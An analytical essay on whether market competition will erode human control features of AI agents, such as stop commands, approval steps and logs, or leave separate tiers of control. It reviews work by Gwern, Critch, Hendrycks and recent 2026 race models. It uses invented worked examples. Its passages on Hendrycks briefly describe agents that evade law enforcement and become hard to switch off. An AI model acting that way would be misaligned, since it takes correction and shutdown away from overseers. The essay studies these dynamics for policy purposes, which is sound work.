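# Race to the bottom or separate tiers: will the least cautious buyers set the standard for AI agents?

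## Two predictions about careless and controllable agents

An AI agent is software that uses a trained AI model to carry out a task over many steps, taking actions such as sending emails, editing files and placing orders. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) notes that organisations are deploying agents rapidly, and it treats agents with a locked-down scope separately from general-purpose ones.

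A controllable agent is one that its user can interrupt, correct, limit and audit. It has control features for this, such as a stop command, an approval step before certain actions, a limit on which accounts the agent may open, or a log of what it did. A careless agent lacks most of these features, or has versions that hardly work.

An AI office assistant tidying a company's shared drive finds 4,000 files that look like duplicates, so it lists them and waits for approval before deleting them. The delay takes up a few minutes of someone's time and gives rivals no advantage, whereas a wrong deletion could lose the company a contract. Most such buyers would probably pay a little extra for the approval step.

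By contrast, an agent that bids for advertising space against other firms' agents can't wait for a person to approve each bid, because the auction closes in a fraction of a second. The buyer may still want a spending cap and a log. But any feature that delays the bid or rules out a winning move gives competitors an advantage.

A segment is a group of buyers with similar needs, such as banks, hobbyists, traders or armed forces. The bidding firm belongs to an adversarial segment, where buyers' gains depend on beating an opponent, so delay or restraint directly hurts them. If the office and the bidder keep buying different classes of agent, each with its own level of control and price or terms, those classes are tiers.

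### What each side predicts

The race-to-the-bottom prediction is that once careless agents are on sale, control falls in every market segment toward the level that adversarial buyers choose and stays there. An office manager who would gladly pay for an approval step can then no longer get one at a reasonable price, or gets a poorly maintained one that fails when it is needed.

The separate-tiers prediction is that the gap between segments will last. Traders and armed forces would buy agents that are harder to interrupt, while office managers would keep buying assistants that ask before acting. The control features of those assistants would not get worse just because other agents lack them.

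Convergence is the wider term, meaning that all tiers move toward one level of control, whether low, medium or high. Strict laws or a series of bad accidents could push every agent toward a high level, and then both predictions would be wrong.

Arguments for the race often run together three claims that need separate proof:

- Somebody will build and sell a careless agent.
- The careless agent will win the adversarial segment.
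- Every other agent will come to resemble it.

Only the claim that other agents will come to resemble careless ones describes a race to the bottom for all agents. A careless agent can exist as long as one seller is willing to offer it, or one hobbyist has an open-weight model, meaning a model whose trained parameters anyone can run and modify. It will win among traders only if control costs them more than it returns. It will change what offices buy only if there is spillover, meaning that conduct in one segment alters safety or product design in another. For instance, several products may share one base model, or a government may relax its rules for everybody at once.

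It also matters which figure falls. Suppose, for illustration, that every agent gets a control score from 0 to 10. Of every 100 agents in use, 80 work in offices and score 8, while 20 serve adversarial buyers and score 3.

| Situation | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 7.0 | 8 |
| A careless agent scoring 0 takes the adversarial segment | 0 | 6.4 | 8 |
| The adversarial share then grows from 20 to 60 in 100 | 0 | 3.2 | 8 |
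| Shares stay at 80 and 20, but office agents sink to 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

When the adversarial share grows, the average halves, from 6.4 to 3.2, even though every office still has its approval step. We therefore can't conclude much from news about the worst or the average agent on the market. A better measure is the highest level of control that ordinary buyers can afford and actually buy. A superb product that only three ministries could buy would keep the market's maximum high but be no use to an office manager.

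### Selection pressure

The core of the argument that there will be a race to the bottom predates the market in agents. The essayist Gwern set it out in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, and has revised the text since. The essay argues against Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which computes and displays the best route but leaves the driving to a person.

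Gwern's economic objection rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about bottlenecks. If a human overseer takes up a share *h* of the time needed for a decision, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In a trading system where the overseer takes half the time, the speed can at most double. As the machine's part gets faster, the person takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so removing the person speeds up the process more. Human checking may even do harm. Gwern reports that in "advanced chess", where people and chess programs play as teams, human partners' mistakes increasingly decided who won from about 2007, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

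Gwern argues that users want agents, and that free markets and military uses penalise a lack of agency. He says some people will choose agents whatever others prefer. He accepts that law, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or even stop adoption, but he expects the pressure for it to remain.

This is a good argument against requiring human approval in a fast contest, but it doesn't extend to every control. An agent can act alone and still have a spending cap, a log and a stop command, none of which adds a person's reaction time to each decision. Gwern's own military example supports this. By 2019, he writes, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards, which would remove the approval step but keep the log.

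Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, extended the claim to the whole economy. In its central story, software that automates management spreads through nearly every industry. Companies that hold back fall behind, so all of them automate, and human control shrinks at each step. In one version, some countries loosen their rules to attract the automated firms, and stricter countries then loosen theirs or lose significance. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to end the same way no matter which firm takes which step, so correcting or closing one company does not avert it.

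Of the early texts, this comes closest to the prediction that everything will come to resemble the careless product. Critch presents it as a story, and it makes the large assumption that every firm competes so hard with every other that the adversarial segment covers the entire economy. A company tidying its shared drive also has competitors, but it seldom has to respond to them within seconds. Critch notes that races to the top and to the middle have historical precedents, and that competition will probably play out differently across industries.

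Two years later Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, supplied a general mechanism. Natural selection operates wherever three conditions hold: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three, Hendrycks argues, since developers copy and adapt whatever succeeds. He appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes. Where copies keep the trait unchanged, it reads:

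Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here, *z* is an agent's level of control, *w* is the number of copies made of it, and a bar marks an average. If less controlled agents are copied more, the covariance between *w* and *z* is negative and average control falls.

That result holds for one pooled population, but buyers do much of the selecting here, and office buyers may favour agents that ask first while traders favour agents that don't. If so, the covariance is positive in one segment and negative in the other, and selection drives the two apart. The premise comes from Hendrycks himself, who writes that different groups will have different needs, with individuals tuning assistants for their own use and militaries running their own projects. Selection can therefore lead to either a race or separate tiers, depending on whether sellers and buyers copy across segments.

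Hendrycks expects the less constrained agent to do better in general. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it. He also expects AIs that are so entangled in daily operations that switching them off is inconvenient to spread more than AIs that are simple to deactivate. Another part of his scenario doesn't depend on competition. Overseers check outputs carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the firm drops the checks to save effort. An office could lose its approval step this way without any pressure from traders. The outcome would look like a race to the bottom but have a different cause and remedy.

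His historical evidence is the move from programs such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine whose explicit rules people could inspect, to deep learning, which performs better and is far harder to inspect. He says that incentives toward safety exist, but the desire for performance outweighs them. This is stronger evidence than a story because a whole field adopted a technique along with its opacity, as would happen in a spillover through shared technology. But it concerns the inside of the model, while sellers mostly build stop commands, access limits and logs around it, so the history of chess programs has little bearing on those controls.

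### What markets reward

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, address the opposite question of when a market rewards safety. This happens when buyers prefer safer products, can tell which ones are safer, and either refuse to buy the rest or pay less for them. The threat of lawsuits, regulation and damage to a company's reputation adds to the incentive.

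They argue that all of these are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model any more than airline passengers can inspect flight software. Developers and regulators also have trouble measuring the risks. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, and firms can move abroad to avoid national rules.

Askell and colleagues describe a race in this setting. If coming first pays more than coming second, a company gains by shifting money from safety to speed, which sets its rivals back and gives them reason to do the same. They then ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not end up at the bottom. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces together "raise the 'bottom'" by making firms bear more of the cost of failures. They say their analysis covers pessimistic scenarios, which assume at least a moderate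 advantage in moving first, and concede that this advantage may not exist.

The paper is about developers hurrying to market, and buyers appear in it mainly as people who can't see what they are buying. Control features may be easier for them to see than other kinds of safety, since an office manager sees the approval step working every week. It is much harder to see whether the stop command would work in an emergency.

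*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) responds to the claim that economic pressure favours AI systems that pursue goals as single-mindedly as possible. Katja Grace argues that if such systems tend to do damage when their instructions are slightly off, the most profitable degree of single-mindedness is somewhere short of the maximum. She adds that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways, though she calls this observation minor and anecdotal. She also suggests that where trustworthiness matters and the performance gap is small, the job may often go to people with tools.

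Grace concedes that competitive tasks are different, because the value of a performance depends on beating the opponent's, so further improvement stays valuable as long as the opponent keeps improving too. She also concedes that buyers will probably choose more agency than is good for society, since some of the side effects fall on others. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered her point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, arguing that existing work already meets her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. That dispute is about existential catastrophe, so its outcome would not settle which agents offices buy.

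These authors disagree less about careless agents than their titles suggest. None of them gives a reason to think that nobody will build careless agents, and Grace's exception for competitive tasks concedes much of what Gwern says about traders. They disagree about how much of the economy resembles a bidding war, and whether habits formed in those parts of the economy spread to the rest of it.

The argument about competitive pressure still appears in recent writing on AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, lists such pressure among the "risk amplifiers" and includes Critch's story as a scenario. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that laboratories build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. This is evidence of demand for AI that acts, but not of demand for AI that nobody can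 stop.

### Nine tests

The older texts argue from mechanisms, analogies and stories, and mostly date from before buyers had many agents to choose from. Evidence on the following points, in this order, can better distinguish between the two predictions. The test on harm from a single careless agent needs careful interpretation, because tiers could survive as products and still leave their buyers unprotected.

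| Test | Result that favours a race to the bottom | Result that favours separate tiers |
|---|---|---|
| What control costs and earns | Most buyers lose more by control features than they gain | Mainly buyers in direct contests lose by them |
| A careless rival | Cautious firms cut control to keep up, even where customers want it | Cautious firms keep both their customers and their level of control |
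| Harm from one careless agent | Harm reaches owners of controllable agents, who stop paying for control | Control protects the buyers who pay for it |
| Consumer, industrial and military grades | Older products slid toward a single low grade | Grades of the same product stayed apart for decades |
| Ship registration | Lax registries pulled down safety across the world's fleet | Safety held or rose although lax registries grew |
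| Choice of jurisdiction by AI firms | Firms serve strict markets while answering only to lax rules | Strict rules bind whoever sells into the market |
| Verification | Buyers cannot tell a working control feature from a hollow one | Trials, audits or experience let buyers tell them apart |
| The agent market of 2025 and 2026 | Control features vanish or decay in products for ordinary offices | Sellers offer distinct levels of control and buyers pay for them |
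| Developers' safety rules | Developers loosen their rules after the least cautious rival does | Developers' rules differ, and the differences last |

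## Estimating what control costs and earns for different buyers

Buyers who insist on control usually give up some speed and have fewer accidents. The first test is to estimate, for each segment, whether the accidents avoided outweigh the work lost. If they don't in most segments, sellers have little reason to keep offering control, and a race to the bottom becomes likely. If control is a net loss only for buyers in direct contests, such as traders and armed forces, most of the market has its own reasons to keep it, whatever those buyers choose.

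Dropping control pays a buyer when

v(N₀ − N₁) + K > s · L · (a₀N₀ − a₁N₁)

Here N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of tasks the agent completes in a day with and without control, and a₁ and a₀ are the accidents per task with and without it. A task is worth v. K is what the buyer loses each day by being slower than a rival, and it is zero for buyers who aren't in a contest. L is the total harm from an average accident, and s is the share of it that falls on the buyer.

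### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. An agent that waits for approvals completes 80 tasks a day and has 0.0001 accidents per task, or 0.008 a day. Without approvals it completes 100 tasks and has 0.001 accidents per task, or 0.1 a day. Each task is worth $10.

Dropping approvals therefore earns the buyer $200 a day and adds 0.092 accidents a day. The break-even loss is about $2,174 per accident ($200 / 0.092), so a buyer who loses more than that keeps the approvals. That probably includes an office whose agent might delete a client's contract, but not a hobbyist whose agent sorts holiday photographs.

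Now suppose the buyer faces competitors, and slowness costs it $1,500 a day in lost bids. The gain from dropping approvals rises to $1,700 and the threshold to about $18,478. The office's threshold doesn't change, because the office loses no bids by waiting.

| Buyer | Daily gain from dropping approvals | Total harm per accident above which the buyer keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| No contest, bears all the harm | $200 | $2,174 |
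| No contest, bears a quarter of the harm | $200 | $8,696 |
| In a contest, bears all the harm | $1,700 | $18,478 |
| In a contest, bears a quarter of the harm | $1,700 | $73,913 |

When an accident costs the buyer between $2,174 and $18,478, offices keep approvals and bidders drop them, although both use the same agent and face the same risk. This split is a small-scale example of what the separate-tiers view predicts. A bidder whose accidents cost $50,000 also keeps approvals, so not every buyer in an adversarial segment need be careless.

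Buyers could also choose an agent that asks for approval only before payments and deletions. Suppose it completes 96 tasks a day and has 0.0002 accidents per task. Outside contests, this version beats having no approvals once an accident costs more than about $495, and full approvals beat it only above about $14,286. Each of the three levels of control then suits some buyers, and limited approvals suit most of those who would have refused full approvals.

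Gwern argued that approvals cost more as the machine gets faster, and the example supports this up to a point. If the agent could do 1,000 tasks a day without approvals, the office's threshold would rise from $2,174 to about $9,274. But it would never pass $10,000, however fast the agent became. At a threshold of $10,000, each unapproved task earns $10 and carries an expected accident loss of $10, so doing more of them gains the office nothing.

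Safer agents weaken the case for approvals more than faster ones do. If the accident rate without approvals fell from 0.001 to 0.0002 per task, the threshold at the original speeds would be about $16,667, and many offices would sensibly stop requiring approvals. A decline in approval steps is therefore weak evidence of a race to the bottom unless accidents are also rising.

### Why sellers offer more than one level

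Buyers may want different levels of control even if no one sells them. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) explains why even a single seller offers several versions of a product. The seller knows how widely customers' tastes vary but can't tell which customer is which, so it offers everyone the same choice of versions and prices. A customer who pays p for quality q gains θq − p, where θ measures how much that customer cares about quality. Each additional unit of quality costs more to produce than the last.

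Under competition, price equals cost, and each customer buys the quality level at which one more unit of quality would cost θ. Because customers differ in θ, several levels are sold. A monopolist also sells several levels but makes the lower ones worse than they would be under competition, so that customers who would pay for the best version don't buy a cheaper one.

In this example, the quality being sold is control, and the figures are again invented. An agent with control level q costs q²/2 to supply. Half the buyers are banks with θ = 6, and half are offices with θ = 4. Under competition, banks get level 6 and offices get level 4. A monopolist offering those same levels could charge an office 16 but a bank only 28, because above that price the bank would buy the office version. Its profit would be 18 for each pair of one bank and one office. If it cuts the office version to level 2 and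 charges 8 for it, it earns less from offices but can charge banks 32, and its profit per pair rises to 20.

The offices end up with half the control they would have had under competition, even though no careless rival caused the cut. The size of the cut depends on the mix of customers. With four offices to every bank, the monopolist would lower the office version's control only to 3.5. Separate tiers remain in either case, but the monopolist may deliberately give ordinary buyers a poor one.

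All this assumes everyone would accept more quality at the same price. Economists call this vertical differentiation. In horizontal differentiation, buyers disagree about which version is better. Schmutzler (2024) puts both into one framework for markets with two sellers. Logs are close to the vertical case, since few buyers would refuse free logs. Approvals are closer to the horizontal case, because a firm bidding in fractions of a second would refuse them even if they were free. A seller has less reason to make the office version worse when the traders it wants to charge more would never buy that version.

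Fixed costs limit how many tiers a market can hold. Mussa and Rosen leave them out of their main model but remark that a fixed cost for each quality would reduce the range to a few separate points. Suppose it costs $2 million a year to test and support an agent with a proper approval step, and 10,000 offices each pay an extra $20 a month for it, or $2.4 million a year in total. If 2,000 of them leave, the income drops to $1.92 million, which is less than the tier costs to run, although 8,000 offices still want it. Small segments risk losing their tier this way even when their buyers estimate that control earns them much more than it costs.

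Software has a different cost structure, which *Screening in Digital Monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2024) builds into the same theory. Nearly all the expense is in developing the best version, and copying it or removing features costs nothing. It would be efficient for every buyer to have the best version, but the monopolist removes features for some buyers so that it can charge others more. It also develops a worse top version than would be efficient. When the model includes competing firms, more buyers get the full version, because any quality that a rival could also supply becomes free, but the firms invest even less in the top version.

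Once a developer has written a control feature such as a stop command or an action log, adding it to the cheapest plan costs very little. If it is missing there, the likely reason is pricing rather than pressure from careless rivals. A rule against stripped-down versions would help only partly, because in Dall'Ara and Sartori's model, a seller that cannot offer them gives the full product to a larger share of buyers but invests less in its quality.

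Competition between sellers is another reason for tiers. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, studied firms that decide whether to enter a market, then choose a quality, then set a price. In their model, richer customers will pay more for quality, and production costs nothing. Two firms with the same quality would undercut each other until the price reached zero, so one chooses the highest quality available, the other chooses a lower one, and both make a profit. Barigozzi and Ma (2018) call this softening of price competition a basic principle of their field.

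When the two firms' qualities are fairly close, the better firm's revenue is proportional to (u₂ − u₁)/u₂ and the other's to (u₂ − u₁)/u₁, where u₂ is the higher quality and u₁ the lower. Suppose incomes run from 1 to 3, buying nothing is rated 1, and the better firm's quality is 10. If the lower firm then raises its quality from 5 to 9, the better firm loses four-fifths of its revenue and the lower firm loses eight-ninths. A company known for agents that ask first would have a similar reason not to copy a careless competitor, provided that buyers can see the difference.

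The result depends on the number of firms. Shaked and Sutton assume that the richest customer has between two and four times the income of the poorest, so the market has room for only two products. If three or more firms are already in the market, all of them choose the top quality and none makes any money. Even a small cost of entry therefore keeps a third firm out. A wider spread of incomes makes room for more products, but Shaked and Sutton could not prove that the firms would then choose different qualities.

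In this model, products converge on the highest quality because quality costs nothing to supply and every customer wants more of it. In a contest, approvals cost something to supply and not every buyer wants more of them. The theory gives reasonable grounds to expect several levels of control wherever buyers differ, but it doesn't help predict what happens when one buyer's purchase damages another's business.

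### Safety spending by a provider and its customers

Many agent products run on a base model that another company trained, so the seller of the product controls only part of its safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build on it. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies move in this order:

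1. The provider enters the market and chooses how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety investment of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Investment here means collecting data for safety training and training on it. If the provider supplies n data points and a firm adds k, the firm's cost per unit of output is

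c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

The constant a is the accident cost that would remain with perfect training, b sets the size of the avoidable cost, and β sets how quickly more data reduces it. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits any one firm's task less well than the firm's own data. In the main model only the firms pay for accidents, but the provider still invests because it earns higher fees from a safer model.

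Each firm has a target level of safety and makes up any shortfall in what the provider supplies. This target is higher than the level that would maximise the industry's total profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. That gain mostly cancels out across the industry. With five firms, fairly similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, the formulas give each firm a target about 1.9 times the level that maximises industry profits.

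More competition can also reduce safety, because additional rivals shrink each firm's profits and with them the return on having fewer accidents. On the same assumptions, going from two firms to ten lowers each firm's target by about 38%. Tsoy shows that competing firms invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated, even as the absolute level of investment falls.

The provider pays for all of its investment but recovers only part of the benefit through fees, so it may invest too little. The firms would together pay for more, but each bargains alone and has no reason to pay on behalf of the others. But the provider's investment serves every customer at once, so with enough customers the provider may invest so much that the firms add nothing. It also invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges for each unit of text processed.

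Tsoy also finds that requiring a minimum level of safety, whether for the provider's model or for the firms' products, never lowers total investment in the model and raises it when the minimum is high enough to matter. But a very strict minimum may drive the provider out of the market or lead firms not to adopt the model. If a government moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, investment doesn't change, because the provider passes the cost on through its fees.

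This is a theoretical result, with no data on what companies spend. Tsoy treats the firms as identical, assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, and excludes catastrophes by considering only lower-impact errors that decline predictably with more training data. The most important assumption here is that safety investment never makes the model less useful. In the worked example, approvals reduce output by 20 tasks a day, and the case for careless agents depends on such losses. Tsoy's finding therefore applies much better to the travel agency than to the firm that bids for advertising. For ordinary businesses, it is modest evidence against a race to the bottom, as long as accidents cost the firms something.

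### Where the estimate goes wrong

Some controls cost the buyer little or nothing. If keeping a log doesn't slow the agent, the left side of the inequality is zero, and any harm the log prevents justifies it, for bidders as well as offices. An analyst who applies the cost of approvals to all controls will greatly overestimate how much contests discourage control.

The opposite mistake is to overestimate how many accidents a control prevents. Suppose staff in the worked example click "approve" without reading the requests. The accident rate stays at 0.001 per task, and the approvals prevent only the accidents on the 20 tasks that the agent never gets to. The office's threshold then rises from $2,174 to $10,000. Many offices would be right to drop such approvals, though they might do better to read the requests.

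Accidents are also hard to count because they are rare. An office can measure the work it loses to approvals within a week, but at 0.008 accidents a day it would wait 125 days, on average, for one accident. The typical loss can also be far below the average. If 99 accidents in 100 cost $200 and one costs $500,000, the average is $5,198, well above the office's threshold, but most offices will have seen only $200 accidents. Records pooled across many buyers, such as an insurer might hold, would give a better estimate than any one office's experience.

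Harm to outsiders is a more serious problem, because even a buyer with perfect figures would choose too little control. Suppose an accident does $5,000 of harm, a quarter of it to the buyer and the rest to customers whose records the agent leaks. Dropping approvals earns the office $200 a day and adds $115 a day to its expected losses, so it comes out $85 ahead, but the customers' expected losses rise by $345 a day. Limited liability has a similar effect, since a company with $50,000 in assets has little reason to treat a $1 million accident as worse than a $50,000 one.

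Control could then fall across ordinary offices even if they were not competing and had no careless rival to copy. This would look like a race to the bottom, but slowing down the traders would not stop it. The remedy would be to set a minimum standard or to make buyers bear more of the harm through liability or fines. Little of this was in place at the start of 2026. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk-management initiatives were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into law.

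In an appendix, Tsoy adds outsiders' losses to the calculation and finds that the best level of safety investment may go up or down. Safer models cause less harm per use, but they also lower firms' costs, so firms produce more, and the extra use leads to more of the accidents that remain. The case for more investment is strongest when training can remove most of the harm.

Contests may also spread to buyers who were not in one before. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, discuss what happens when agents let people search, apply and bargain with very little effort. Their clearest example is job applications, as many employers report receiving several times more than in earlier years. An applicant who reads every letter before the agent sends it will apply for fewer jobs than one who doesn't, and that matters more as each employer receives more applications. They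 expect something similar in bargaining, where an agent could open talks in January 2026 about a flat for the summer of 2027 and continue long after a person would have given up. Apart from the reported rise in job applications, most of this is argument about what agents will do.

If they are right, K depends on how many others have dropped control rather than being fixed for each segment, and it can rise from zero in a market that used to be calm. The $1,500 in the worked example is also money that competitors take from one another. Suppose ten bidders each lose $10,000 per accident. The first to drop approvals gains $780 a day. Once all ten have dropped them, they are equally fast, so the $1,500 disappears and each is $720 a day worse off than when they all waited for approval.

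The owner of the marketplace can change these numbers. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond to large numbers of easy-to-send messages by charging for posts and listings or limiting them. A job site that allowed each applicant 20 applications a month would remove most of the advantage of sending applications without reading them first.

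## Checking whether a careless rival forces cautious firms to follow

A rival's conduct affects the inequality for dropping control only through K, the daily loss from being slower than a competitor. A careless rival therefore changes a firm's best choice only if the two compete for the same prize and speed strongly affects who wins it. When an advertising firm stops waiting for approvals, for example, a nearby office that doesn't compete with it loses nothing.

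Many competing firms don't meet both of these conditions. Two consultancies may want the same contract, but if the client spends three months comparing proposals, a ten-minute approval step won't decide who wins it. Two warehouses on different continents may both profit from faster agents without taking customers from each other. Two firms bidding for the same advertising slot, however, meet both conditions.

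Even then, the firms may not be following each other, because some would gain by dropping control even if every rival kept it. A careless rival changes the behavior only of a firm that would have stayed cautious if its rivals had too. An agreement to keep control can hold among firms that would all rather be cautious, but not among firms that gain by breaking it whatever the others do.

### Two firms and a shared disaster

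Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this worry mathematically in 2016, in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, the advantage of finishing first can lead developers to give up safety. Each developer decides only once how much to give up, so none can watch a rival and respond.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (the maximum). Safety advances meanwhile at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1. Once the more advanced firm's capability passes the level that safety has reached, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end the profits of both. Until then, firm i earns

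πᵢ = exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

Here Aᵢ is the firm's own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. The constant α measures how much the firm's own progress raises its profit, and the smaller constant β measures how much the rival's progress lowers that profit.

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither firm gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other and with safety advance only as fast as safety does. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard λ, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, changing risk.

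| Effective hazard λ | Equilibrium | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not pacing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing | Above 1 |

When the hazard is low, a firm that races does better than it would if both paced forever, whatever its rival does, so the rival isn't forcing it to race. When the hazard is high, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. A firm's best choice depends on what its rival will do only when the hazard is intermediate.

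The intermediate range is (1 − g)β wide, so it shrinks as the firms take less business from each other. This expresses mathematically the condition that firms must compete for the same prize. If β were 0.1 instead of 1 in the example, the range would run only from 0.95 to 1.

Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas with λ = 0.9, pacing forever is worth 0.400 per unit of initial profit to two firms that start level with safety, and racing forever is worth 0.345, so both firms would prefer to pace. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448. That loss of only about 1.5% is enough to make the cautious firm race.

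At intermediate hazard, the firms can escape this if each paces as long as the other does and races forever once the other stops. The threat works only if they can see each other's progress. A firm that hides its work for a time L builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and if L is too long, pacing collapses. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased systems.

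### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar problem with illustrative numbers. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

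The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ. In Gan's baseline κ is 0.075, so a head start of a year multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the total hazard, added up over the whole race, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25% and π = 0.5, the sum is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule set the same pace for all three laboratories, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%, because none of them would lose the prize by waiting.

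| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed decides twice as much as in the baseline | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed decides half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Speed has no effect on who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

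These figures support the condition that speed must decide who wins, but they are a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set κ to produce that result. The contest also explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule when the risk is lower. Its share is about 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, compared with 65% in the baseline. The rest of the gap arises because each laboratory counts only its own third of the danger it adds.

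If one laboratory cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06% while the other two remain free to choose, those two also slow down, but only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This achieves 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

Gan's formulas also cover the reverse case, which has received much less attention, where one laboratory becomes slightly more careless than the rest. With three laboratories at the same speed, the others copy a small change by one of them if the prize is more than three times the value that each laboratory keeps whether it wins or not. If the prize is smaller than that, they move in the opposite direction. In the baseline the ratio is exactly three, so the others, which race because they already benefit from racing, have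 no reason to change their speed when one laboratory speeds up slightly.

### People playing a race

Firms in these models calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put real people in a race instead. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each player running a company developing a technology.

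In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. A player who chose Unsafe also earned 1.4 more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random, with an expected length of nine rounds. The player in front won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level.

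A player who won or tied could then lose everything earned in the race. The chance rose with the player's share of Unsafe moves, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The following table applies these rules to a nine-round race in which each player makes the same move every time.

| Maximum risk | Expected earnings if the opponent always plays Safe | Expected earnings if the opponent always plays Unsafe |
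|---|---|---|
| 10% | Safe 59, Unsafe 109 | Safe 5, Unsafe 61 |
| 60% | Safe 59, Unsafe 49 | Safe 5, Unsafe 27 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the opponent chooses. At 60%, a player does best by matching the opponent, so a careless rival does force a cautious player to follow.

The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's main hypotheses, which they had registered in advance. Players did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their moves either. The researchers added the 10% group later. Its players appear to have chosen Unsafe more often than the others, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

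In the main exploratory regressions, which cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe and held an average position in the race, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of switching to Unsafe by about 1.9.

That is what following would look like, but the evidence is fairly weak. Researchers who search their data after the main predictions fail will find some patterns by chance. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the opponent's effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The title's claim about falling behind has even weaker support. The main estimate for a player's position is significant in one of the two most detailed regressions (p = 0.048) but not in the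 other (p = 0.113). Every participant had a rival, so we can't tell how many would have chosen Unsafe without one.

### From speed of development to control features

Both 2026 models and the experiment concern the speed of development, and none of them includes buyers choosing an agent or deciding whether it should have an approval step. Their results apply to products only where a control feature slows a competitor in a race. Approvals cause such delays in very fast contests, but spending caps, logs and stop commands mostly don't, so a careless rival puts much more pressure on approvals than on the other controls.

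A laboratory also has to choose one pace for its most advanced work, but a company selling agents can turn approvals off for a bidding firm and leave them on for an office. If the seller loses the bidding firm to a careless competitor, it has no reason to change the office's settings, as long as enough offices remain to cover the fixed costs of offering approvals.

Harm also works differently for buyers of AI agents. In both models, a disaster destroys the careful firm along with the careless one, so a firm acting alone gains little from caution. But an office that requires approval before deletions protects its own files, and other offices' carelessness doesn't reduce that benefit unless harm can spread from one buyer to another.

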